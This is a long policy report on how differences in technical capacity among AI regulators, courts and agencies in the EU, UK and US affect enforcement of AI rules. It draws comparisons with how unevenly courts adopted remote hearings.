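# Unequal technical capacity among regulators and the enforcement of AI rules

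## Who enforces AI rules, and why their technical skill matters

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) now cover hiring software, chatbots, synthetic images and the safety of the largest models. No one body enforces them all. A complaint about an AI product may go to a national authority, a bank supervisor, a city's consumer office, a state attorney general or a judge. These bodies differ a good deal in technical capacity, which is the ability to understand, test and make findings about the technology they oversee. That capacity depends on their people, tools, access to information, money and working routines. Some employ engineers and own testing tools, while others have neither. Enforcement includes detecting a breach, investigating it, proving it, imposing a sanction and successfully defending the decision on appeal. There is a fair amount of evidence, most of it from outside AI, on whether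 unequal capacity makes enforcement weaker in some places than in others, and whether companies can turn the difference to their advantage.

### The kinds of enforcer

The simplest kind of enforcer is a single regulator responsible for one subject across a whole territory. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has this role for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, describes the Office's authority over the rules for these models as exclusive.

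A sector agency oversees one industry and deals with AI only where that industry uses it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on such agencies to oversee some high-risk AI systems, meaning systems used in a listed sensitive area or as a safety part of a regulated product. According to the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, the financial supervisor normally checks the high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services.

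For most other systems, the Act relies on national market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems once they are on the market. Each country chooses its own. The list of national contact points in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* includes Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection centre, Lithuania's communications regulator and, pending a final decision, a Spanish agency that deals only with AI. These bodies bring very different experience to cases involving machine learning.

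In the United States, much of the enforcement falls to the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them under state law. The office is a generalist one, so AI cases compete with every other kind. Courts also enforce the rules by reviewing regulators' decisions and hearing private lawsuits. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the software company Workday had to face claims that its product unlawfully screened out applicants at other firms. Judges do not conduct their own investigations, though, and have to rely largely on what the two sides' experts present.

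In federated regulation, several authorities, each with its own territory or sector, enforce common or overlapping rules. In the EU, one law applies everywhere, with national authorities enforcing most of it and the Commission enforcing the part on general-purpose models. In the United States, federal agencies apply existing law to AI, while states and cities add their own rules where federal law does not displace them. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois's human rights law has required notice of AI use in employment decisions and prohibited its discriminatory use, while New York City has a separate law on automated hiring tools (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer that uses the same screening product in Chicago and New York has to satisfy both laws.

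### One complaint, six steps

A hypothetical case shows where regulators need technical skill. In 2028, a logistics company in an EU country buys software that reads CVs and scores each applicant, and its recruiters work down from the top of the list. The case is set in 2028 because an amendment of July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for employment AI to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Ranking tools of this sort are high-risk under the guidance in the European Commission's *Employment*, even where recruiters are free to overrule the ranking. A woman with good references is rejected at two in the morning, eleven minutes after applying, and suspects the software.

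Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the market surveillance authority. Routing a complaint takes modest skill. Someone has to recognise that a rejection sent at two in the morning may have been made by a machine, and know which colleague handles such cases. Otherwise the complaint sits in a general queue. In New York City, for example, Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. State auditors later called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of those calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the auditors' report.

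A country can have an AI law but no authority to take complaints. In April 2026, Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) counted Denmark among only three member states with a national AI law. Yet in August, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that the country had still not designated a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to file complaints.

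The authority requests documents from the software's maker. The Act entitles it to the technical documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. It needs technical skill to know what to ask for, such as error rates by group, the version history, or the label the system learned to predict (past hires, perhaps, or managers' ratings). If it asks for "all relevant information", it may get only marketing material, or tens of thousands of pages. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, quotes the policy analyst Alex Engler's judgement that many American agencies lack both the legal authority to make companies keep or hand over such material and the technical ability to audit it.

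The impact ratio, the measure New York's law uses, is the women's shortlisting rate divided by the men's.

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 280 of 800 (35%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 0.80 |
| Office jobs | 20 of 200 (10%) | 32 of 400 (8%) | 0.80 |
| All jobs | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 88 of 600 (14.7%) | 0.49 |

Much of the gap behind the overall ratio of 0.49 arises because women mostly applied for office jobs, which had few places. Within each kind of job the ratio is 0.80, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce with numbers this small. To investigate further, a tester would feed the software thousands of pairs of CVs that are identical except for a first name or an eighteen-month career break, and compare the scores. An authority with nobody who can do this will either rely on the 0.49 and probably lose the case later,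 or accept the company's explanation and end an investigation that deserved another month.

An authority that lacks the skill to test an AI system will also find it hard to justify access to the source code. It may see the code only if it needs it to assess the system, and only after tests based on the maker's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Other bodies depend on the authority too. Under the amended rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, an equality body that suspects discrimination gets its documents through the market surveillance authority and, if they do not settle the matter, has to ask that authority to organise a test.

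If the paired CVs show that the software marks down career breaks, finding a violation still requires connecting that fact to a particular legal duty, which takes a lawyer and an engineer who can understand each other. Reviewers can reach very different results from the same material. In New York, the city department reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential ones. Nobody has adjudicated those 17, so the true number may be lower, but the gap would remain wide even if the state auditors were wrong about many of them.

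For most breaches by a large company, the EU AI Act caps the fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To set a fine below that cap, the authority has to establish how many applicants the fault affected and for how long, which requires reading logs and version histories. In New York, the penalty runs up to $1,500 per violation per day, so the enforcing department cannot calculate the total without knowing when the violation began.

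If a company appeals and hires statisticians to challenge the authority's decision, the decision has a good chance of surviving if an outsider can rerun the authority's tests and get the same result, and if someone on its staff can explain them to a judge. Technical skill does not protect a decision from other defects. On 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled the €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on the procedural ground that Italy had no jurisdiction over the company.

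Because a complaint must pass through all six steps, modest differences in how reliably authorities handle each one compound. If an authority handles each step correctly 80% of the time, and success at one step does not affect the next, about 26% of sound complaints get through all six. At 95% per step, about 74% do. Real steps are not independent, and nobody has measured these rates, but the calculation is a reason to take small weaknesses seriously.

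### The argument in four premises

The claim that unequal capacity undermines AI rules depends on four premises:

1. Technical capacity differs widely among the bodies that enforce AI rules.
2. The differences persist. Weak bodies do not catch up merely because time passes.
3. The differences change enforcement: bodies with less capacity detect, prove and punish fewer breaches, or do so less reliably.
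4. Companies can exploit the differences.

A reader can accept some of these and reject others. For instance, if the gaps close within five years, they are a temporary early problem.

Comparing regulators' staff, money, tools and powers helps show how widely their capacity differs, and some of these figures are already available. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers were about to begin. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states. Headcounts are easy to misread, because the 36 staff are one unit of a larger office and national authorities also run test schemes and help desks for companies.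 A body can also have technical skill but lack legal power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI models, and only in the EU can that body act on what it finds.

It is harder to establish whether gaps in technical capacity persist, because that takes years of observations of the same regulators. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires member states to provide enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI and to report on resources every two years. The first reports were due in August 2025, so there are not yet successive reports to compare.

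Showing that capacity changes enforcement requires comparing results across regulators that differ in capacity but are otherwise alike. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of disinformation rules around the world, concludes that legal powers alone do not indicate enforcement capacity. However, its data cannot separate the effects of new laws from those of larger staffs because both arrived in the same period, a common problem in such comparisons. Banking, securities and data protection matter here because they have much longer records of inspections, penalties and appeals.

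Companies can exploit differences between regulators through choices such as where to put their headquarters or which supervisor to answer to. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a more lenient rule or a weaker enforcer applies, without changing what the business does. Evidence for it has to rule out other explanations for these choices, such as tax.

AI enforcement does not yet provide much of this evidence. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety incidents, and campaigners were urging it to go on to evaluations and fines. This report therefore uses evidence from courts and from e-government, the delivery of public services online. Courts everywhere faced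 the same technology, remote hearings, at about the same time during the pandemic, and e-government has a record of some two decades across nearly every country. Both can show whether public bodies diverge when a new technology arrives and whether the slower ones catch up. However, they measure technology adoption, a body's use of technology in its own work, rather than technical capacity, and a court can run excellent video hearings without having anyone who could follow the table above.

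### The case for variety, and for political will

Many people would dispute this argument, some because they think variety among regulators is useful. The best-known version of that idea comes from the American judge Louis Brandeis, who in 1932 described a single state as a possible laboratory for experiments that the rest of the country need not risk. Nobody knows yet whether a cybersecurity agency or a consumer office makes the better AI enforcer, and a single regulator would commit everyone to one guess. New York can serve as an example for this side too. The city tried a new kind of law, auditors published its faults, and the department agreed to most of their recommendations, including interviews and live demonstrations of the tools. Other cities can start from the corrected version. This view can accept that capacity differs widely, but it needs weaker regulators to copy stronger ones,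 so it depends largely on whether the differences persist.

Others hold that political will matters more than skill. The Regulatory Review's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact* recounts a warning by the legal scholars Gstrein, Halleem and Zwitter that enforcement of the AI Act could be uneven because countries differ in their priorities as well as their skills and resources. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats regulators' resources as a design choice for governments, and on that reading an understaffed authority is the result of its government's decision. New York's department could have consulted the city's own technology office about possible violations but, according to the auditors, did not.

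A government may be willing to enforce AI rules and still not find the people to do it. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that governments generally struggle to recruit technical specialists and that few fields have fiercer competition for talent than AI. Willingness to act also doesn't guarantee that enforcement succeeds. Italy's authority, for example, imposed an emergency ban on ChatGPT and investigated for years, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes, but its fine did not stand.

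Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Technical capacity as defined here includes working routines, so New York's failure to consult its own experts counts as weak capacity, while someone who thinks political will matters more would call it lack of interest. But the two sides also predict different results when an agency gains engineers and its political leaders stay the same. If political will is what matters, the agency's enforcement record should hardly change.

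## What technical capacity is and how it is measured

To learn whether hiring engineers improves an agency's enforcement record, a researcher needs to know the agency's technical capacity before and after the hiring. Counting engineers is not enough, because people are only one of the five parts of technical capacity, and an agency can have plenty of one part and almost none of another.

### The five parts

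For the CV-scoring software, the people are the engineers and lawyers, and the tools include a secure computer that can run the software thousands of times. Testing a general-purpose model takes far more computing power. Access means that the authority actually has the training data, the logs and a working copy of the product. Money pays for all of this and for defending the decision on appeal two years later. Routines, the least visible part, cover who opens the complaint, how the tester records each setting, and when staff should ask another office for help.

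One part of technical capacity can rarely replace another. An engineer without the software can do little more than read the company's description of its product, and the software is no use to an authority where nobody can run it. Money is a partial exception because it can pay for contractors, but someone on the staff still has to tell them what to look for and judge their findings.

The tools for some tests may not exist. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared EU, US and Chinese policy documents with the research of the time and found that many of the techniques the documents relied on were immature or missing. For instance, regulators had no way to verify whether a company was training a very large model, and nobody had yet written evaluations for many kinds of risk. Comparisons between regulators should leave out tests that nobody can run, because being unable to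 run them does not make one regulator weaker than another.

### Powers without engineers, and engineers without powers

Legal authority is the right to demand documents, order tests and impose penalties. A regulator with all of these rights and no engineers could lawfully obtain the source code of the CV software but would have nobody to read it.

The nearest real example may be the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which can examine the data behind a system it suspects of discrimination. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the EHRC's difficulty with biased AI was less about powers than about capacity, according to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). But a legal power can bring in some capacity from outside. At the same hearing, William Malcolm of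 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, described a new power to require technical reports from third parties at the company's expense. The ICO will still need staff who can frame the questions and notice what a report leaves out.

An expert institute that cannot compel documents has the reverse problem. Suppose a government employs eighty researchers to test AI models, gives them a large computing budget, and relies on companies to lend the models voluntarily. The institute has a great deal of technical capacity, possibly more than any regulator in its country, but it loses access to a company's models as soon as the company stops lending them. If it finds something alarming, it can only publish the finding or pass it on. In the survey of middle powers described earlier, most bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on their findings.

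A regulator's access is part of its technical capacity, while its right to demand access is part of its legal authority. People easily confuse the two because regulators usually get access by using that right.

Independence is a body's freedom to reach findings that its government or the companies it regulates dislike, and political will is its leaders' readiness to commit staff time to a case. Technical skill guarantees neither, since a well-equipped agency may still drop a case under pressure from a minister.

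Technical capacity is probably most easily confused with technology adoption. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 study of UK regulators, separates the two as "regulation of AI" and "AI for regulation". In June 2026, the DRCF (2026), a forum for cooperation on digital regulation, published four UK regulators' accounts of their own use of generative AI. One of them, the Competition and Markets Authority, is developing an AI agent that goes through online purchases as a customer would, looking for breaches of consumer law such as charges added late in the checkout. This work led to investigations of eight businesses and advisory letters to a hundred others, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

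An authority's own use of AI can therefore directly help it enforce rules. That does not mean it could analyze the inner workings of a company's AI model, although the people who built the authority's agent would probably do better than most.

### The same staff, a different workload

A regulator can have all five parts and still be overwhelmed. If two authorities each have twelve equally good specialists who work 44 weeks a year, each has 528 specialist-weeks a year. If checking one AI product properly takes six specialist-weeks, an authority that oversees eight firms with five products each needs 240 specialist-weeks to check everything once, or about five and a half months. An authority in a small country that has attracted forty global firms, again with five products each, needs 1,200 specialist-weeks, or about two years and three months, by which time the companies will have changed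 most of the products.

A breach is much less likely to come to light in the small country, even though its specialists are competent and run their tests properly. Any judgement of capacity therefore has to account for the number of firms, the number of products and how often the products change. The rate of change is hard to estimate for software, since a product that a regulator approved in March may behave differently after an update in April.

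Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, shows how much workload matters. Its online safety technology director, Andrew Breeze, told the committee that it had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, which is a lot for a regulator. But Ofcom also estimates that its online safety rules cover about 150,000 services, or 2,500 for each of the 60 specialists. This ratio is crude because a giant platform takes far more work than a small forum. However, Breeze said that many small services are quite risky and that those based abroad have less reason to cooperate, so a regulator cannot leave them out of the count.

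### What the usual measures miss

Headcounts are the easiest measure to collect, but they depend heavily on whom the regulator decides to count. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, reported about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device and expected 7.5 within a year, according to techUK, a trade association for technology companies. This figure is not directly comparable with Ofcom's sixty, because the MHRA counted only people who work on a single kind of product, while Ofcom counted staff across its whole organisation.

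Counting only specialists requires an agreed definition of a specialist. The US Congress told the federal personnel office to create a job category for AI work and to estimate each agency's needs by July 2022. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) found that the office had done neither by that November. Without such a category, a person who audits algorithms may appear in the records as a statistician, an economist or an IT manager, and two agencies with identical teams can report very different numbers of specialists.

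Budgets can mislead as a measure of capacity, though they look more objective. The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in 2012 and was still the same in early 2026, with a small rise expected. Stephenson described the freeze as a 35% cut over ten years, during which the EHRC also took on new duties such as gender pay gap reporting. A total budget also doesn't show how much is spent on AI.

Self-assessment can reveal weaknesses that no outsider would see, but regulators answer with an audience in mind. At the 2026 hearing, Breeze said that keeping pace with AI was a challenge Ofcom had the resources to meet, while Stephenson called the lack of resources a significant problem for the EHRC. Both may well be right, but regulators have a reason to stress their gaps when they want a bigger grant and to play them down when they have to defend their record.

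Researchers can score laws instead of asking regulators about their capacity. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) do this for seven countries and the EU in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, and tie each score to a particular provision so that readers can check it. They state that the scores describe what a policy provides on paper and do not estimate success in enforcement. A government could therefore improve its score by passing a law that provides for a testing laboratory, even if the laboratory never opens.

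### How ready UK regulators were, and what they have reported since

The Alan Turing Institute's study, commissioned by the UK government's Office for AI, remains a useful account of regulators' capacity because it covered their ability to oversee AI as well as their use of it. The researchers wanted a survey tool to track the readiness of every UK regulator, but found that nobody had a full list of them, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They compiled their own, ranging from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates people who shoe horses. They then piloted the tool and interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes.

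Interviewees at both large and small regulators reported gaps in the skills of individual staff, within organisations and in coordination between regulators. Gaps within organisations came up most. Many regulators had no good way of acquiring and sharing knowledge about AI, and interviewees largely blamed weak senior leadership. This is self-assessment, with the faults just described, and cannot be used to rank regulators. The complaint about leadership is more credible than most, however, because people seeking more funding are unlikely to do so by criticising their own managers. If it is right, many of these regulators lacked routines for acquiring and sharing knowledge as much as they lacked engineers, and hiring would have solved only part of the problem.

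The interviews predate ChatGPT, and later evidence on UK regulators is patchy. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In January 2026 Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle, the technology and business secretaries, wrote to 19 regulators (the letter is on the UK government's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* page). They asked each regulator for a plan by May, with steps such as guidance, approval processes that suit AI products and supervised trials for companies, and for annual reports on how regulation had enabled innovation and growth. They did not ask how many technical staff a regulator had or what its staff could test. In the public summary of its reply, the ICO (2026) promised a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents but gave no staffing figure.

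The EHRC's position seems to have changed little. Local Government Lawyer reported its earlier complaint that the government had given it no additional resources to apply a new set of AI principles. In February 2025 the government said it would discuss regulators' future capacity needs with them before its next spending review. A year later, Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC had never had that discussion. The law firm Bird & Bird's January 2026 review, *AI regulation in the UK*, also found some regulators slower to respond to AI than the four in the DRCF. None of this is a second survey, so nobody knows how much the average UK regulator's capacity has changed since 2022.

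### What US agencies built, and what they left undone

More figures are available for the United States, but most of them concern agencies' own use of AI. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho, Sharkey and colleagues, 2020) searched public sources between January and August 2019 for machine learning at 142 federal agencies, excluding military and intelligence bodies and agencies with fewer than 400 employees. It found 157 cases at 64 agencies where machine learning had been deployed or considered for a core function. Only a third of the tools were fully in operation. The report attributes 70% of the cases to about 7% of the agencies. Its list of the ten heaviest users, which leaves out department-wide totals, adds up to 77 cases, or about half, but both figures show that a few agencies account for a large share of the cases.

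Computer scientists on the team then rated each tool's sophistication as lower, medium or higher. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, counted as lower; a carefully tuned random forest, which combines many decision trees, as medium; and an advanced use of deep learning on patent examination rules as higher. The public documents gave too little detail to rate 61% of the tools. Of all the tools, 12% clearly earned the top rating, or 31% of those that could be rated.

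Sophistication is a doubtful guide to capacity. An inspector may be better off with a simple formula that she understands than with a neural network that only the contractor understands. An agency could probably get the top rating by buying a modern chatbot, without hiring anybody. The share of tools that agency staff built themselves, 53%, is a better guide because building tools takes engineers. But Engstrom and colleagues deliberately excluded agencies' oversight of companies' AI, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision of trading algorithms. An agency with no AI tools of its own could, in principle, be very good at regulating companies' AI.

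Lawrence and colleagues measured something closer to regulatory work. They split two executive orders and one act of Congress on AI into 45 separate requirements, then searched in late 2022 for public evidence that agencies had carried them out. They reported that they could confirm fewer than 40%, though their itemised count is nearer a quarter. For more than half of the requirements, they could not tell whether agencies had complied.

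One requirement was that agencies publish plans for regulating AI. Eighteen months after the deadline, only five of the 41 agencies that were probably subject to it had done so. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services had identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and more than 32 active collections of AI-related information. Both are large departments that had to complete the same form, so the difference between their responses is one of the better illustrations of unequal capacity, or at least of unequal effort.

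It is hard to know whether the agencies' low compliance reflected a lack of skill or of political will. Lawrence and colleagues blamed a lack of expertise and staff, but also weak leadership and vague orders that did not specify which agencies they covered. A follow-up study, *Assessing the implementation of federal AI leadership and compliance mandates*, used data up to October 2024 and found 86% compliance with a later duty, against 12% for the earlier plans. The two duties did not cover the same agencies, so the comparison is loose. Still, the agencies can hardly have multiplied their technical staff in two years, so clearer instructions and firmer leadership probably explain much of the difference, which gives some support to the view that political will matters more than skill.

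Since 2020, federal agencies have also had to publish inventories of their AI uses. In late 2022, 76% of the 220 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues examined had not published one. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had published an inventory that listed no uses. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier found a prototype chatbot there, though the department may since have dropped it.

The totals have also varied for reasons that have little to do with AI use. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, lists the 157 cases from 2020, more than 1,200 in a count by Congress's audit office two years later, and just over 700 in the government's online database in September 2024. The last figure is lower because the auditors had included planned uses and the government was still assembling the database. Compliance has improved since, but Brookings' *Assessing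 the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that the scale and pace of AI use still vary significantly by agency.

### Why regulators fall behind the companies

Regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more, as von Knebel points out in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2020 about 60% of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry, 24% into universities and less than 2% into government. Regulators' share must be smaller still, because government includes research laboratories and the armed forces. These figures probably overstate the difficulty of staffing everyday enforcement. A good statistician without a doctorate in machine learning could run the paired-CV test, and the tools that US agencies built for themselves show that some public bodies do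 attract engineers. Evaluating the most advanced models is harder to staff, because regulators compete with the model makers for the same few people.

Hiring is also slow. For example, because there is no federal job category for algorithm auditors, managers have to recruit them through a category designed for some other job. If that takes nine months, the strongest applicants will usually have accepted another offer. Slow hiring and low pay are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other.

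The deepest problem may be that the companies regulators are supposed to check hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI. Von Knebel writes that a company can overwhelm a regulator with complex material or hand over only the evidence that suits it, and a regulator that cannot test the claims ends up deciding on the company's data. His best-known example comes from aviation, where Boeing won the right to certify much of its own work and critical faults in the 737 MAX escaped detection. The Federal Aviation Administration was an experienced regulator, so technical expertise does not protect an agency that stops using it to check the company. Relying on companies also makes regulators more dependent over time, because short-staffed agencies that turn to companies for information, and sometimes for staff, have less occasion to build up their own knowledge.

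Regulators could gain technical knowledge by recruiting from the industry, at some risk to their independence. The evidence on that risk is mixed. Von Knebel cites research finding that companies preferred to hire former regulators who had been tougher than average, which would reward staff for doing the job well. He also cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more favourable to the industry in their final year in office. Banning regulators from moving to industry would remove the temptation to favour future employers, but it would also make the work less attractive to engineers, who are already hard to recruit.

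## How unevenly courts adopted remote hearings

In the spring of 2020, courthouses across Europe and North America closed within weeks of one another, and judges had to find another way to hear people. Video calls were the obvious solution, and the software was cheap and much the same wherever a court bought it. The pandemic is therefore a fairly good natural experiment, because an event outside anyone's control affected many similar courts at once, and differences in how they responded probably came from the courts themselves. There is no comparable experiment for AI regulators, because their laws took effect at different times and gave them different powers.

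The courts' adoption of remote hearings is an imperfect experiment because infection rates differed, some courts had moved their documents online years earlier while others still used paper, and some judges needed a new rule before they could hold a hearing by video. It is also an example of technology adoption, and inferring technical capacity from adoption requires a further argument.

### The first months in American state courts

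*How Courts Embraced Technology, Met the Pandemic Challenge, and Revolutionized Their Operations*, a 2021 study by the American non-profit The Pew Charitable Trusts, covers all 50 states and Washington, D.C. The researchers read the emergency orders that state supreme courts issued between 1 March and 1 August 2020, along with about 70 other studies and reports, and focused on debt, eviction and child support cases. The orders show what a court allowed, which can differ from what its judges did. Connecticut's supreme court issued none, but some local courts there held remote hearings anyway.

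Neither Texas nor Michigan had held a single civil hearing by video before the pandemic. Between 1 April and 1 June 2020 Texas held more than 122,000 video hearings and Michigan more than 35,000. That is roughly 4.2 and 3.5 per thousand residents, so the two states moved at a similar pace. By the end of February 2021 the Texas total, civil and criminal together, had reached 1.1 million. (Pew also puts the Michigan hearings at nearly 200,000 hours. That would be almost six hours each, so the figure probably adds up every participant's time online.)

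National associations of chief justices and court administrators had called on courts to use more video technology in 2006, but most had moved slowly. The pressure to adopt it increased in 2020, when a court without video could hear almost nobody. Regulators rarely face that kind of pressure over AI. An authority with no engineers can still stay open, answer letters and close cases, and outsiders may take years to notice that it has never tested a product.

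Courts still varied a good deal in what they offered. Pew found that before the pandemic, online services differed widely between states and between cities and counties within a state. By November 2020, 82% of state courts allowed or encouraged remote hearings and 15% required them. Access to filing remained more uneven. Ten states joined the 37 that already let people without lawyers file electronically, but these systems did not cover every kind of case. People without lawyers had almost no way to respond to a debt claim in eight states, or to file papers in an eviction case in nine. In ten of the 43 states whose courts normally handle changes to child support, a parent who had lost a job and had no lawyer could not get the payments changed promptly while courthouses were shut.

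Litigants with lawyers gained most. Electronic filing let large debt collectors file thousands of similar suits in bulk. In April 2020, while California's courthouses were closed, collectors filed as many suits there as in April 2019. In the states with data from before the pandemic, fewer than one in ten defendants in these suits had a lawyer. More than 70% of the suits ended in default judgment, a ruling for the collector because the defendant never responded.

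Remote hearings helped some people who had no lawyer. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the failure-to-appear rate in eviction cases fell from nearly 40% in 2019 to about 13% in February 2021, presumably because joining a call is easier than taking a morning off work. By then, federal restrictions on evictions had also changed which cases reached a judge, so remote hearings cannot account for the whole drop.

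The debt collectors' experience is somewhat relevant to AI companies. The collectors dealt with many courts at once and had staff to learn each new system, while most of the people they sued first encountered the system when they had to defend themselves. This was not regulatory arbitrage, because the collectors did not seek out the courts with the weakest technology.

### Why hearings took longer in Texas

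Counts of remote hearings show that courts had the technology, but not how well they used it. *The Use of Remote Hearings in Texas State Courts* (Ostrom, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) measured one aspect of that use, the length of hearings. For this study by the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that advises American courts, 52 judges in eight counties logged their time for three weeks in April 2021. Travis County supplied 21 of the judges and Brewster County one. About 85% of the entries were for remote work. Pretrial hearings averaged 70 minutes when remote and 52 minutes in person, a difference of 34%.

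Ostrom and colleagues report a total of 1.25 million logged minutes for 52 judges, which cannot be right because it comes to almost 27 hours per judge per working day. Their comparison of hearing lengths does not depend on that total. It uses 1,440 remote and 246 in-person entries for pretrial work, but the in-person entries are spread thinly across case types. Only five were for contract disputes, and these averaged 13 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for remote contract hearings.

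The 34% also depends on weighting the eleven case types equally. Without contract disputes it drops to a little over a quarter, and weighting each type by its number of remote hearings raises it to about 42%. Remote hearings are longer in both cases, but I am wary of the exact size of the gap because the few matters judges heard in person during the pandemic were unlikely to be typical.

Fifteen of the judges discussed the results in focus groups. They attributed the extra time mainly to technical problems, such as parties who could not log on, weak connections and documents that would not upload. They also mentioned unprepared parties and higher attendance. Hearing a defendant who attends takes longer than the few minutes needed for a default judgment, so some of the extra time comes from more defendants being heard, which is a benefit.

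Technical problems may explain less of the extra length of remote hearings than the judges thought. Ostrom and colleagues cite a Nevada study of child abuse and neglect cases in which remote hearings ran about 39% longer than in-person ones. Technology delays occurred in 21% of the remote hearings and lasted two minutes on average, which adds less than half a minute to the average hearing. Focus groups in Nevada described broader and deeper discussion in remote hearings, which probably explains more of the difference.

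Some Texas judges used the technology much better than others. One began giving divorcing couples without lawyers the forms they needed to complete before their remote hearing, and the share who arrived ready to finish their case rose from about 25% to nearly 90%. The forms would have worked for in-person hearings too, so the gain came from a better routine. Most judges were themselves setting up links and teaching people to use Zoom. Ostrom and colleagues suggested that courts consider hiring "technical bailiffs" to do this work.

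### California after the emergency

Remote hearings outlasted the pandemic. The Judicial Council of California's *Report on the Use of Remote Technology in Civil and Criminal Actions* (2025) counts about 1.2 million civil and 550,000 criminal proceedings from September 2024 to August 2025 in which at least one person took part by video or telephone. All 58 of the state's trial courts, one for each county, used the technology, and all but one certified that their equipment met the state's minimum standards.

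California's courts no longer differ on the simplest measure, but they still differ in spending and equipment. The courts reported spending $77.8 million on remote technology in those twelve months. Los Angeles accounted for $49.6 million of that, or 64%, while it held about a third of the proceedings. Thirteen courts reported spending nothing, and five sent no figures. Los Angeles runs its own platform, while one Alameda County courthouse relies on laptops, yet both courts could certify that they met the standards.

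San Francisco reported 65,217 remote criminal proceedings. Riverside, a county with about three times as many people, reported 117. A lack of equipment can hardly explain the difference, because Riverside also held more than 52,000 remote civil proceedings. Its judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers may prefer to do criminal work in person, or the court may count proceedings differently. The Judicial Council does not give each court's total number of hearings, so readers cannot calculate what share was remote. Several courts also sent only partial data.

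*California courts log 1.75 million remote hearings as satisfaction tops 90%* (California Courts Newsroom, 2026) reports high satisfaction, but court workers gave more than half of the answers to the main survey. Only 1.3% of them reported a negative experience, compared with 10.2% of outside users. In Los Angeles, which ran a separate survey of outside users only, 16.6% called their latest remote hearing bad. The two surveys worked differently, so these results do not prove that Los Angeles, the biggest spender, has the worst system, but they give no sign that the money bought a better one.

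### Europe's index of court technology

The best source for comparing countries is the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, collects data on court systems from national correspondents and checks their answers for consistency. CEPEJ's *European judicial systems* (2024) uses 2022 data to score 46 court systems, counting the three in the United Kingdom separately.

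The deployment index measures which tools courts have. CEPEJ weights each tool by its importance, what it can do and how widely courts have installed it. An electronic filing system that replaces paper, for example, scores higher than one that still requires a paper copy. CEPEJ adds up the weighted values and converts the sum to a scale from 0 to 10. A second index, for use, works the same way but replaces the extent of installation with the percentage of actual use.

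As an invented example, suppose filing is worth 4 points, a system that requires a paper copy earns half of them, and the factors are multiplied. A country with such a system in every court gets 2 points for deployment. If lawyers file only a tenth of their cases through it, the country gets 0.2 points for use.

| Court system | Deployment, all tools | Use, all tools | Deployment, digital access | Use, digital access |
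|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 8.5 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Romania | 8.1 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
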